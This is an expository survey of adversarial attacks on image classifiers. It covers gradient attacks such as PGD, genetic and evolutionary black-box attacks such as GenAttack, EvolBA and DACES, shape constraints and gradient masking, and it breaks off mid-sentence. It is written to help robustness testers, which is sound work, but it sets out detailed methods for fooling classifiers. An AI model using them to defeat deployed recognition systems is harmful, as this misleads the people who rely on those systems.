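# Genetic algorithms and shape constraints in testing the robustness of image classifiers

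## Attacks on image classifiers, gradients and genetic algorithms

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Most classifiers today are neural networks. Deliberately altering a picture, often too slightly for people to see, can make the network pick a wrong label. If the correct label has not changed, the altered picture is called an adversarial example, and the alteration is called a perturbation.

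Testers look for adversarial examples to find out how far they can rely on a classifier. Most use gradient attacks, which compute how the network's error changes with each pixel and then adjust the pixels to increase the error. Search-based attacks generate altered pictures without computing gradients, run the classifier on each one and keep the better candidates. Genetic algorithms, based partly on biological evolution, are a well-known search of this type. They usually need many more runs of the classifier than gradient attacks do, but they put few restrictions on the kind of change being tested. This is useful when the change has to be a round sticker or a plausible shift in exposure.

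### The attack as an optimisation problem

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write a greyscale image of $h \times w$ pixels as a vector of $hw$ intensities between 0 and 1, and a colour image as a vector of $3hw$. The network turns this vector into one raw score per class (the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_m$), and a last step, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

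$$f(x)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_m}}$$

People usually read these numbers as probabilities, and the label is the class with the highest probability. An output of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox gives the label "cat".

A loss function condenses this output into a single number that grows as the output gets worse. The common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For a picture of a cat, a probability of 0.7 for "cat" means a loss of about 0.36, and a probability of 0.01 means a loss of about 4.6. With $x$ for the original picture, $y$ for its correct label and $d$ for the perturbation, the attacker's problem is

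$$\max_{d \in S} \; \text{loss}\big(f(x+d),\, y\big)$$

where $S$ is the set of perturbations that the attacker may use. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their account of robustness around this expression. They also put it to work in training, by looking for model parameters that keep the worst-case loss small. Nine years later Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, start their survey of evolutionary attacks from the same formula. Gradient attacks and genetic algorithms can therefore tackle the same problem, and differ in how they look for the maximum.

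The set $S$ of allowed changes matters because nothing else in the formula keeps the image's correct label from changing. A search that could turn a cat into a convincing dog would raise the loss without finding an error in the classifier. Mądry and colleagues mostly use an L-infinity limit, which caps how far any single pixel value may move. With a cap of 0.1, a pixel at 0.5 may end anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and every pixel may move at once. Other researchers count the altered pixels (the L0 distance) or measure the straight-line distance between the two image vectors (L2). Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these measures matches human judgement of similarity perfectly.

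Some attacks instead choose the mistake first and look for the smallest change to the image that produces it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues used this approach to generate the early examples that Carlini and Wagner describe. Either kind of attack can be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any incorrect label, while a targeted attack must produce a label that the attacker chose beforehand. A success rate means little unless the reader knows which kind of attack was used and what its target was. Targeted attacks are harder, and their difficulty depends on the label chosen. Getting a cat labelled as a lynx is presumably easier than getting it labelled as a bus, so Carlini and Wagner report results for the easiest wrong class, a random one and the hardest.

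It also means little unless we know what the attacker could see. With white-box access, the attacker can read the model's parameters and compute its gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs. Each submission is one query, and the number of queries is the usual measure of an attack's effort. Some black-box models return the full list of scores, while others return only the label, which is much less informative. If a change lowers the score for "cat" from 0.70 to 0.64, an attacker who sees the scores can tell that it helped, long before the label changes, while one who sees only the label still gets "cat" and can't tell whether the change had any effect.

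*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) sorts attacks by the information they use. Besides gradient-based and score-based attacks, it lists transfer attacks, which build adversarial examples on a substitute model in the hope that the target makes the same mistakes, and decision-based attacks, which need only the final label. Many score-based attacks use the scores to estimate the gradient numerically. The simplest method changes one input value at a time and measures the effect on the score, which takes about 150,000 queries per gradient for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Practical estimators need far fewer queries. A genetic algorithm uses the same scores without estimating the gradient.

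*A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) notes that gradient-based and score-based methods both fail when the model returns only labels. The Boundary Attack, by Brendel and colleagues, still works in this setting. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, typically random noise, and takes small random steps that tend towards the original, keeping only those that preserve the wrong label. On ResNet-50, a standard network for photographs, its median squared perturbation per pixel value was about 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. The best of three gradient attacks reached 7.5 × 10⁻⁸, and the other two did worse than the Boundary Attack. A search that uses only labels can therefore perform comparably to methods with full access to the model, at least when the goal is a small perturbation spread over the whole image.

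### Following the gradient

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list with one entry per pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The fast gradient sign method uses it once: it moves every value by the full allowed amount, up where the entry is positive and down where it is negative. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and returns to the allowed set after each. Mądry and colleagues give the update as

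$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \,\text{loss}(f(x^t), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_{x+S}$ is the projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. The method is called "descent" although it climbs the loss, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. For an L-infinity limit, the projection simply clips each pixel to its allowed range. If the original pixel was 0.5, the cap is 0.1 and a step moves the pixel to 0.63, the projection sets it back to 0.6. A second clip keeps every value between 0 and 1 so that the result is still a picture. Testers usually run PGD several times from random starting points within the set and keep the best result.

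PGD needs a differentiable path from the input to the loss. If a step on that path rounds its values or makes a hard yes-or-no choice, a tiny change to the input usually has no effect on later steps, and the computed gradient is zero or undefined. The path must also include whatever produces the perturbation. For example, if the attacker controls an object's rotation, the gradient must pass back through the software that draws the object.

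Following the gradient also does not guarantee reaching the highest loss. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) describes this problem for a continuous version of the attack. The attack stops wherever the gradient is zero, which can be at a peak or at a saddle point, where the loss is level but still rises in some direction. It also stops on the boundary of the allowed set when the gradient points straight out. Even if the attack reaches a peak, there may be a much higher one elsewhere.

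Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images, for networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The runs ended at many widely separated points, yet their final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist that gradient methods do not find. This is good evidence for the problem they studied, in which every pixel may change independently within a small limit, but not for problems where the attacker may only turn an object or move a sticker, because the loss can vary quite differently there.

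Finally, the allowed set must be easy to project onto. A box of pixel values is very easy, but the set of all pictures that differ from the original by exactly one black disc is harder. PGD would take a step that changes every pixel a little, then have to find the disc closest to that faint, scattered change. That disc might be in an unhelpful place, or it might be the same disc as before, so that the attack gets stuck.

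### Searching with a population

Evolutionary algorithms compare candidates, here perturbations, instead of following a gradient. They keep a population of candidates and rank them by fitness, the score that the search tries to improve. The fitness can be the loss itself for an untargeted attack, and the probability of the chosen class for a targeted attack. Dong and colleagues describe a general loop, which works as follows for an image attack.

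1. Create an initial population, for instance fifty random perturbations within the allowed set.
2. Apply each perturbation to the picture, query the model and compute the fitness.
3. Select parents, giving fitter candidates a better chance.
4. Combine parts of two parents into a child (crossover).
5. Change some of the child's values at random (mutation).
6. Evaluate the children, then choose from parents and children together which candidates survive into the next generation.
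7. Return to step 3 until the label flips or the query budget runs out.

A genetic algorithm uses only the model's scores for each candidate. It doesn't depend on how the model computed those scores or how the candidate was turned into an image, so it still works when these steps involve rounding, rendering software or discrete choices. However, it needs many queries. Fifty candidates over a hundred generations take 5,000 queries for one image. Each gradient that PGD computes shows how the loss responds to every pixel, whereas a query returns only a handful of scores for one candidate. Genetic search therefore works best when a few numbers describe the perturbation, and works poorly when it must set 150,000 values independently.

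Several relatives of this loop appear in work on classifiers, and the names matter less than what each does to produce the next candidate:

- A genetic algorithm makes new candidates by selection, crossover and mutation.
- Differential evolution adds a scaled difference between two existing candidates to a third.
- An evolution strategy draws new candidates at random around its current best estimate, and adapts the size and often the direction of that scatter as it proceeds.
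- A particle swarm gives each candidate a velocity and steers it towards the best position that it has visited and the best that the swarm has visited.
- Random search, in the simple form that attacks use, keeps one candidate, tries a random change and accepts the change only if the score improves.

*A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems* (2018) gives the rule for differential evolution as $u = a + F(b - c)$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are three different members of the population chosen at random and $F$ is a fixed scale. The new candidate takes some of its values from $u$ and the rest from an existing member, and replaces that member if it scores at least as well. Because the step size depends on $b - c$, the steps are long while the population is spread out and shrink as the candidates draw together, without a preset schedule.

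Most of these methods rely on scores. Dong and colleagues compare five evolutionary attacks on images in detail. Three use scores or class probabilities, including GenAttack, a genetic algorithm that evolves whole-image noise. The other two use only labels. Much like the Boundary Attack, they accept only candidates that the classifier mislabels and rank them by how little they change the image, measured by distance or number of pixels.

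### Two senses of shape constraint, and four ways to keep one

A domain constraint is a rule that an input must satisfy to be possible or meaningful in its field. Shape constraints are domain constraints on form, which can mean the form of a function or of the altered region of an image. For example, an attacker might change a photograph's tones with a function that assigns a new brightness to each old one. If the function must always increase, a point that was brighter than its neighbour stays brighter, and the result looks like a change of exposure. A constraint on the altered region might limit the attacker to pixels inside a circle, as in a test of round stickers.

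The average of two rising curves is also a rising curve, so the set of rising curves is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. Averaging two pictures that each have a black disc in a different place gives a picture with two grey discs, which breaks the rule, so the set of such pictures is not convex. Convex sets suit both projection and crossover. Michalewicz points out in *A Survey of Constraint Handling Techniques in Evolutionary Computation Methods* that a crossover that takes a weighted average of two valid parents always produces a valid child if the valid set is convex, but may not otherwise.

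Researchers in evolutionary computation have dealt with constraints for decades, and a tester can use four of their basic techniques here. A tone curve described by ten numbers that must strictly increase illustrates how these techniques differ.

The tester can **reject** every candidate that breaks the rule. This is simple and uses no model queries on rejected candidates, but ten independent random numbers fall in rising order only about once in 3.6 million draws. Starting from a valid curve and making small mutations produces valid candidates much more often. Coello Coello (2002), in *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms*, warns that a search stagnates if its first population has no valid candidates, because every candidate then has a fitness of zero. Michalewicz tried rejection on five numerical problems in which valid points made up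 at most 0.5% of the space. It did worse than the other methods he had discussed, even though he started it with a valid population. He explained that invalid candidates carry information, and that a search can sometimes reach the best valid point more easily by passing through invalid ones.

It can **penalise** violations instead. For the curve, with values $c_1$ to $c_{10}$, the fitness becomes

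$$\text{loss} \;-\; r \sum_{i=1}^{9} \max(0,\; c_i - c_{i+1})$$

so that a curve pays in proportion to how far it dips. (Level stretches escape this penalty; a strict rule would require a small minimum rise.) The trouble lies in choosing $r$. With a small $r$ the winner may be a curve that still dips, because the gain in loss outweighs the fine. With a very large $r$ the method amounts to rejection. Coello Coello recommends a penalty just above the level at which invalid candidates start to win, and admits that this level is hard to find. More elaborate schemes add more numbers to tune: one that he reviews needs 30 parameters for six constraints with two levels of violation. Rahimi, Gandomi and colleagues (2022), in *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms*, found the same complaint still current twenty years later, along with a tendency of penalties that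 grow over time to settle too early, sometimes on an invalid answer. A tester who uses penalties has to check the final candidate against the rule, since a misclassified picture from outside the allowed set counts for nothing.

Another option is to **repair** the candidate. Sorting the ten numbers makes any curve rise, provided no two are equal. The search may use the sorted version only to compute the fitness, or may also replace the original with it in the population. Coello Coello reports that repair works well when a candidate can be fixed with little computation, but he knows of no standard way to design a repair. PGD's projection is a repair that always moves to the nearest valid point.

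The tester can also encode candidates so that none can break the rule. To produce a rising curve, the search can evolve ten positive gaps, which are added up one after another and rescaled so that they total 1. Any setting of the gaps then gives a rising curve. A disc can be encoded as three numbers, two for its centre and one for its radius. Averaging the numbers of two parents gives another disc, whereas averaging their pictures does not. Coello Coello calls such translations decoders. Among other things, a good decoder must be able to produce every valid candidate, and small changes in the code should make small changes in the result. Failing to produce every valid candidate is the more dangerous fault for a tester, because the search then covers a smaller set than the test is supposed to cover, and the tester can't detect this from the results.

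Encoding also weakens the case for abandoning gradients. If the path from the ten gaps to the loss is differentiable, an attacker can use the gradient with respect to the gaps to increase the loss, and every step stays valid. Gradient attacks already handle simpler constraints this way. Carlini and Wagner's attack, as Brendel and colleagues describe it, keeps pixel values in range with a tanh function, which maps any number into a fixed interval. The disc is harder to handle because shifting a hard-edged disc by a hundredth of a pixel usually changes no pixels, so the gradient with respect to its centre is zero almost everywhere. An attacker could blur the edge during the attack and sharpen it at the end. Such constraints may therefore require only a different encoding of the perturbation, not a genetic algorithm.

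### What a failed attack leaves open

When an attack on an image fails, either the allowed set contains no adversarial example or the attack missed one, and the tester cannot tell which from the failure alone. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, because it finds a misclassified image within the set. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after every attack in the test has been tried. Because attacks can miss adversarial examples, this figure is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against a perfect attacker. Adding an attack can lower the figure but cannot raise it.

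A formal proof shows that no perturbation in the set changes the label of a given image. The share of images that are correctly labeled and have such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Suppose a model labels 92 of 100 test images correctly. If attacks succeed on 40 of those and proofs cover 30 others, robust accuracy lies between 30% and 52%, and the remaining 22 correctly labeled images are undecided. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner distinguished between proving a lower bound and using attacks to find an upper bound. They noted that proofs were much harder to carry out and that all attempts up to then had relied on approximations.

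Their own paper shows that an upper bound can be far too high. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to harden networks, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner wrote stronger gradient attacks and found adversarial examples for every image they tried, so the defence had stopped the earlier attacks without removing the adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues' figures of 89% for digits and 46% for small photographs are also upper bounds, though they come from much stronger attacks.

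Each bound also depends on the set of changes the attack is allowed to make. An adversarial example found among rising tone curves is also adversarial under any wider set that includes those curves. If the search finds none, the other changes in the wider set remain untested. A constrained search therefore has some value even where PGD is the stronger attack overall, since it may find adversarial examples for images on which PGD failed, or test changes that an L-infinity limit rules out.

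When a genetic algorithm finds errors that a gradient attack missed, this does not yet show that the search had to be genetic. If the attack lacked access to the model, a tester who owns the model can often supply it. A smooth approximation can sometimes replace a step that has no gradient. A misleading gradient, which some defences produce by accident or design, may call for a different loss or more restarts. If projection cannot enforce a constraint, a better encoding may. Testers therefore need to establish which of these obstacles stopped the gradient attack whenever a genetic algorithm outperforms it in this way.

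## GenAttack: a genetic algorithm that changes every pixel

GenAttack uses a genetic algorithm to find noise that makes a classifier return a wrong label chosen in advance. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018) designed it for black-box attackers who can read the class probabilities but not the logits. It can change every pixel, within an L-infinity limit. PGD handles such a limit easily, so GenAttack shows what a genetic algorithm can do when the only obstacle to a gradient attack is lack of access to the model's gradients.

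### From one generation to the next

The attack makes six copies of the picture and adds random noise to each, drawing a separate amount within the limit for every pixel value. The attack then queries the classifier on all six candidates and computes the fitness of each from the probability of the target label $t$:

$$F(x) = \log f(x)_t - \log \sum_{j \neq t} f(x)_j$$

Alzantot and colleagues chose this formula to reward a fall in the other classes' probabilities as well as a rise in the target's, but the two always happen together because the probabilities add up to 1. If the target has probability $p$, the fitness is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the target's log-odds, which ranks the candidates exactly as $p$ would. The logarithm only changes the spacing between their scores, so a rise in $p$ from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds about as much fitness as a rise from 0.001 to 0.01. This matters early in a targeted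 attack, when the target's probability is usually tiny.

The attack next turns the fitness values into selection probabilities with a softmax:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{F_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{F_k/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly selection favours the best candidates. Suppose there are three candidates, with target probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. Their fitness values are −3.89, −2.94 and −2.20. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 0.020, 0.053 and 0.111, which add up to 0.184, so the selection probabilities are 0.11, 0.29 and 0.60. At a temperature of 0.3, the selection probabilities are 0.003, 0.08 and 0.92. The attack draws both parents independently from these probabilities, so at the lower temperature it would pick the best candidate as both parents about 85% of the time. The child would then be a copy of that candidate unless mutation changed it.

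The best candidate passes unchanged into the next generation, so the top fitness never falls (unless the model gives random answers). Children fill the other five places, and each takes every pixel value from one parent or the other. Mutation then adds a random amount, at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the limit, to each value with probability $\rho$. This can push a value past the limit, so the attack clips every value back into its allowed range. Crossover alone cannot break the limit, since each value comes from a parent already within it. The cycle repeats until the classifier gives the best candidate the target label or the budget runs out.

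The released code, UCLA Networked & Embedded Systems Laboratory's *GenAttack* (2018), handles clipping a little differently. It clips the picture it submits to the classifier but leaves the underlying noise in the population unchanged. This version of repair corrects a candidate only to compute its fitness.

### An error in the printed crossover rule

The paper and the code also differ on how much each parent contributes. According to the formula in the paper, a child takes each value from parent 1 with probability

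$$p = \frac{F_1}{F_1 + F_2}$$

This makes sense only if fitness values are positive, but they are negative while the search is running. A positive fitness needs a target probability above one half, and by then the target is already the top label and the attack has ended. The printed rule therefore favours the worse parent whenever the two differ. For the two better candidates above, the one with fitness −2.20 would supply 2.20/5.14, or 43%, of the child's pixel values, and the one with −2.94 would supply 57%.

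The code uses the selection probabilities instead. At a temperature of 1 the better parent supplies 0.60/(0.60 + 0.29), or about 68%, and at the code's default temperature of 0.3 it supplies about 92%. The formula is probably a slip in the write-up, because the paper's sentence introducing it also mentions selection probabilities. Someone who reimplemented GenAttack from the paper alone would still get a crossover that works against selection.

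The paper reports a population of six for all its main experiments, but the commands supplied with the code use four for handwritten digits and small photographs, along with a temperature of 0.1. A tester who runs those commands probably won't reproduce the published query counts exactly.

### Evolving fewer numbers

Six is a small population for a genetic algorithm. Alzantot and colleagues compared several sizes on 20 images and found that larger populations succeeded in fewer generations but used more queries overall. Since the best candidate keeps its old score, a population of six needs five queries per generation after the first.

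Large photographs still posed a problem because they contain so many values. Inception-v3, the ImageNet classifier in these tests, takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values. GenAttack therefore evolves the noise on a 96 by 96 grid, which has 27,648 values, and enlarges it to the size of the picture by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of the nearest grid points. The enlarged noise cannot vary sharply from one pixel to the next, so the search covers only part of the set that the L-infinity limit allows.

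Mutation also becomes gentler when the search stalls. Each time 100 generations pass without a better top candidate, a counter $n$ goes up by one, and the attack sets

$$\rho = \max(0.1,\; 0.5 \times 0.9^n), \qquad \alpha = \max(0.15,\; 0.4 \times 0.9^n)$$

At first, mutation alters about half of the noise values, each by up to 40% of the limit. After sixteen stalls, these figures have fallen to their minimums of a tenth of the values and 15% of the limit.

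Together the two measures cut the median number of queries on Inception-v3 from 97,493 to 11,081. In an example from Alzantot's *GenAttack* instructions, the classifier labels a squirrel as a parking meter after 74,171 queries without the measures and 11,696 with them. Both comparisons switch on the two measures at once, so they do not show how much each contributed.

### Queries saved, and failures found

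The main competing method was ZOO (zeroth order optimisation), which estimates the gradient by making small changes to one pixel value at a time, using two queries per value. Estimating the full gradient for Inception-v3 would take 536,406 queries, so ZOO updates the picture after each pair of queries. On large pictures, it also reduces the perturbation's dimensions and concentrates on the values that seem most important.

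Alzantot and colleagues tested both attacks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10 and 100 photographs from ImageNet. The models had classified all of these images correctly, and each image received a random target label. GenAttack could use up to 100,000 queries per image on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and up to a million on ImageNet. The researchers also ran Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack with full access to the models, and they tested a second version of Inception-v3 whose training data included adversarial examples made on other networks.

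| Model | L-infinity limit | Carlini and Wagner: success | ZOO: success | ZOO: median queries | GenAttack: success | GenAttack: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.30 | 100% | 98% | 2,118,222 | 100% | 996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 100% | 93.3% | 2,064,798 | 96.5% | 804 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.05 | 100% | 18% | 2,611,456 | 100% | 11,081 |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 0.05 | 100% | 6% | 3,584,623 | 95% | 21,966 |

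The medians cover only successful attacks, so ZOO's figures for Inception-v3 come from the few images on which it succeeded. Even so, GenAttack needed over 2,000 times fewer queries than ZOO on the small images and over 200 times fewer on ImageNet.

The genetic algorithm explains only part of GenAttack's saving over ZOO. Most of the saving seems to come from not working through the picture value by value. Two other attacks from 2018 estimated gradients, as ZOO does, but by changing the whole picture at random. On Inception-v3, the attack by Ilyas and colleagues had a median of 14,737 queries at the same limit of 0.05, and AutoZOOM had a median of 13,099, though it changed some pixels by as much as 0.75. GenAttack needed about 25% fewer queries than the first and 15% fewer than the second. It would have needed far more than either without decaying mutation and low-resolution noise, and Alzantot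 and colleagues took the idea of low-resolution noise from AutoZOOM. Square Attack, a later random search with no population, needs fewer queries than GenAttack.

For a tester, the column for Carlini and Wagner matters more. Their attack, which uses the model's gradients, succeeded on every image in all four rows, so GenAttack found no failure that theirs had missed. GenAttack failed on 35 of the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and on five of the 100 ImageNet images with the adversarially trained model. A tester who relied on GenAttack alone would have wrongly counted those images as robust to the chosen targets. GenAttack's advantage is that it does not need access to the gradients. This is valuable to an outsider testing a commercial service, but the model's owner already has that access.

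### Defences that process the picture first

Some defences alter every picture before the network sees it. Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values to fewer levels, and JPEG compression discards fine detail and rounds what remains. Both break the differentiable path from the picture to the loss, which is a form of gradient masking, but GenAttack does not use that path. On ImageNet, it succeeded on 95% of the images against bit-depth reduction, with a median of 16,301 queries, while ZOO succeeded on 8%. Against JPEG compression, GenAttack succeeded on 89%, with a median of 23,822 queries, while ZOO succeeded on 0%.

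The rounding explains much of this gap. Removing three bits from pixel values with 256 levels leaves 32 levels, about 0.03 apart. A very small change to one pixel usually rounds back to the same level, so ZOO measures no difference and estimates a slope of zero. GenAttack can change every pixel by up to 0.05, which is enough to move many of them to another level and measurably change the scores.

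Alzantot and colleagues raised the limit to 0.15 for the JPEG test, three times the value in their other ImageNet tests. They had defended 0.05 by citing a 2017 competition whose limits ran from about 0.02 to 0.06, and 0.15 is far outside that range. The 89% result therefore does not show how GenAttack would have done against JPEG compression at the usual limit.

The researchers used the same larger limit against total variance minimisation, a defence that drops half of the pixels at random and reconstructs the picture from the rest. Because this randomness gives the same picture a different score each time, GenAttack averaged the scores from 32 queries for each candidate. The researchers counted a success only if the classifier returned the target label three times in a row. The attack succeeded on 70% of the CIFAR-10 images, but the median number of queries rose to about 188,000. The defence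 also cut the model's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 80% to 40%, so few people would have used it in that form.

These tests include no white-box attack, so they cannot show whether the genetic search found failures that a well-designed gradient attack would have missed. Alzantot and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access can often succeed by applying the real transformation when running the model but treating it as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient. ZOO's failure is evidence that estimating gradients from tiny input changes breaks down under rounding, but it does not show that gradient attacks in general fail.

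### Genetic search with help from gradients

Petra Vidnerová and Roman Neruda published a genetic attack on classifiers in 2016, before GenAttack. Several later methods also evolve a population but use more information to guide the search. *POBA-GA* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2019) includes the size of the perturbation in the fitness, so the less visible of two equally effective changes scores higher. In GenAttack, the size of a change does not affect its fitness as long as it stays within the limit.

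Chen and colleagues claim success rates comparable with white-box attacks in most cases, but it is unclear from their description how much of this is due to the genetic algorithm. In one passage, they start the population partly from the output of seven other methods, including gradient attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's. In another, they start from random noise of different strengths and sizes. If some of the starting points came from gradient attacks, the search was refining existing adversarial examples, and the attacker needed white-box access to some model to make them.

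*GenGradAttack* (Agarwal and Pope, 2024) explicitly combines genetic search with gradient estimation. After the crossover step in GenAttack's loop, it estimates a gradient from the model's scores and moves the child along it. Dong and colleagues call this kind of mix of population search and local improvement memetic computing, and consider it promising where some gradient information is available. Agarwal and Pope report a median of 556 queries on MNIST, against 996 for GenAttack, and 7,254 on Inception-v3, against 11,201 for GenAttack in their own comparison.

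These savings are doubtful because estimating a gradient also takes queries. Agarwal and Pope use central differences, which compare the score just above and just below the current value. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, so a full estimate for a single child would take 1,568 queries, almost three times the median for the whole attack. They do not say whether their totals include these queries. The four counts they give for individual images are 26, 96, 5,986 and 42,956, and each is one more than a multiple of five. GenAttack's code produces totals of this form for a population of six, because it counts one query at the start and five per generation. The totals therefore probably leave out the gradient queries, in which case 556 and 996 do not measure the same thing.

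### Evolution strategies that see only labels

An attacker who sees only the label cannot compute GenAttack's fitness. Researchers working on this harder problem have mostly turned from genetic algorithms to CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. CMA-ES draws each batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and uses the better ones to set how widely the next batch is spread in each direction. *Efficient Decision-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Yinpeng Dong, 2019) introduced an early attack of this kind, which creates one new candidate per generation.

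Tajima and Ono (2024), in *EvolBA*, evolve all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 picture directly. The full covariance matrix would have about 23 billion entries, so they keep only its diagonal, one measure of spread per value. Their attack starts from a misclassified picture at the boundary where the label changes. It scatters candidates around this picture and steps towards those that are still misclassified and close to the original, and away from those that have regained the correct label. It then moves in a straight line towards the original until it is back at the boundary. The fitness is the distance from the original plus a penalty of 1,000 for a correct label. Even the noisiest starting pictures have distances well below 1,000, so correctly labelled candidates rank behind all misclassified ones.

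Whether EvolBA beats HopSkipJump, which estimates the direction of the boundary from random queries near it, depends on the network. In a test on 50 images with 30,000 queries each, EvolBA stayed closer to the original on VGG19, with an average distance of 3.09 against 3.28 for HopSkipJump, and on a vision transformer, with 3.08 against 3.37. HopSkipJump was ahead on ResNet-50, with 3.07 against 3.52. On Inception-v3, EvolBA reached 1.85 and HopSkipJump only 31.48, but the much simpler Boundary Attack reached 2.05, so the gap is due more to HopSkipJump's trouble with that network than to evolution. After 10,000 queries, HopSkipJump was ahead on the other three networks, so a tester limited to few queries would have done better with it on those.

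CMA-ES wastes many queries on candidates whose labels provide little information. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026) addresses this with an attack called DACES. It scatters 23 candidates around the original picture and widens the scatter until the classifier mislabels at least one. It then queries only the candidate closest to the original until that candidate regains the correct label. After that it queries about six of the closest candidates, and it queries the whole population only when most of those six have also regained the correct label. This allows 80% more generations for the same number of queries.

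Duwe and colleagues compared DACES with four other label-only attacks on 200 images per network. They scored each attack by adding up the size of its perturbation over the run, so lower scores are better. DACES averaged 146,325 over seven ImageNet networks, and the runner-up, HopSkipJump, averaged 186,050. DACES did poorly on one of these networks, the vision transformer, where it scored 214,425 and a geometric attack called CGBA scored 103,177. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with a hundred classes, both HopSkipJump and CGBA had better averages than DACES.

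A better reason for using the evolution strategy DACES is that it found a smaller adversarial change than any of its rivals for many ImageNet pictures. Duwe and colleagues took the smallest perturbation that any of the five attacks had found for each picture, and these averaged 1.44. Without DACES, the average rose to 2.26. A tester who can only see labels would therefore gain by adding DACES to the set of attacks. Neither this study nor Tajima and Ono's included a white-box gradient attack in its comparison, so neither shows whether such an attack would have found changes as small or smaller.

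### One pattern for every picture

All of these attacks start again for each picture. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that causes errors on many pictures, which makes the search more expensive but gives the attacker something to reuse. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, evolve such a pattern $\Delta$ with the fitness

$$\Gamma(\Delta) - \lambda \max(0,\; \lVert\Delta\rVert - \varepsilon)$$

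Here $\Gamma$ is the share of pictures that the network gets wrong, $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is the size of the pattern and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The allowed size $\varepsilon$ shrinks from 85 to 35 over 64 generations. The search tests each pattern on 64 pictures and replaces the pictures every four generations, so that the pattern does not adapt to one small set.

Wang and colleagues had to drop GenAttack's rule of keeping the best candidate. When they kept it, a large random pattern from the first generation remained the best candidate for the rest of the run, because removing noise from its children also made them less effective. Without the rule, every pattern had to meet the tighter limit to survive.

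They evolved the pattern on GoogLeNet alone and then applied it to two other networks. Accuracy fell from 69.8% to 40.6% on GoogLeNet, from 76.1% to 30.9% on ResNet-50 and from 81.1% to 58.2% on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. An earlier evolved pattern, by Gupta and colleagues, had lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy to 44.6%, but it took 1,408 generations and had a mean squared change of about 394 on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel values. The new pattern had a mean squared change of less than 50, or a typical change of about 7 levels.

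Evolution seems mainly to have made the pattern smaller. In one example, the network misclassified 51.6% of the pictures in the first generation, when the pattern was random, and 54.7% in the last, while the size of the pattern fell from about 110 to about 40. That is still slightly above the final limit of 35, because a penalty does not guarantee a valid result. ResNet-50 also lost more accuracy than the network on which the pattern had evolved, so the pattern may act partly as general noise that many networks handle badly. Tests with random noise and a gradient-based universal perturbation, both of the same size, would show how much the evolutionary search added, but Wang and colleagues compare their results only with the earlier evolutionary method.

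## Square Attack and AutoAttack: defences that hide the gradient

On models with useful gradients, GenAttack found no failure that Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack had missed. Other models have gradients that don't point towards adversarial examples, even when such examples lie close to the original picture. Researchers call this gradient masking. It makes gradient attacks fail, so the model looks more robust than it is. A search that only compares scores can still find these examples, and the usual choice is a random search called Square Attack.

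### Flat, jagged and random losses

Suppose a classifier takes a single pixel as input, with a value of 0.5, and an attacker may change it by up to 0.1. The classifier gives the wrong label for every value above 0.58. If the loss rises steadily from 0.5 onwards, PGD reaches the error in a few steps. If instead the loss stays at 0.2 until 0.58 and then jumps to 2, the gradient at 0.5 is zero, so PGD has no direction to follow and stays there. A random starting point would get the wrong label about one time in ten, but only because this image has one pixel; random guesses rarely succeed on an image with 150,000 pixel values.

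A jagged loss can send PGD the wrong way. Suppose the loss jumps up by 0.3 at every hundredth (0.50, 0.51 and so on) and slides down by 0.2 before the next jump. Its slope is negative almost everywhere, so PGD moves left, away from the error. But over longer distances the loss rises to the right. It is 0.5 higher at 0.555 than at 0.505, so an attacker who compares the loss at those two points will go right.

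Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which the design of a defence can cause masking:

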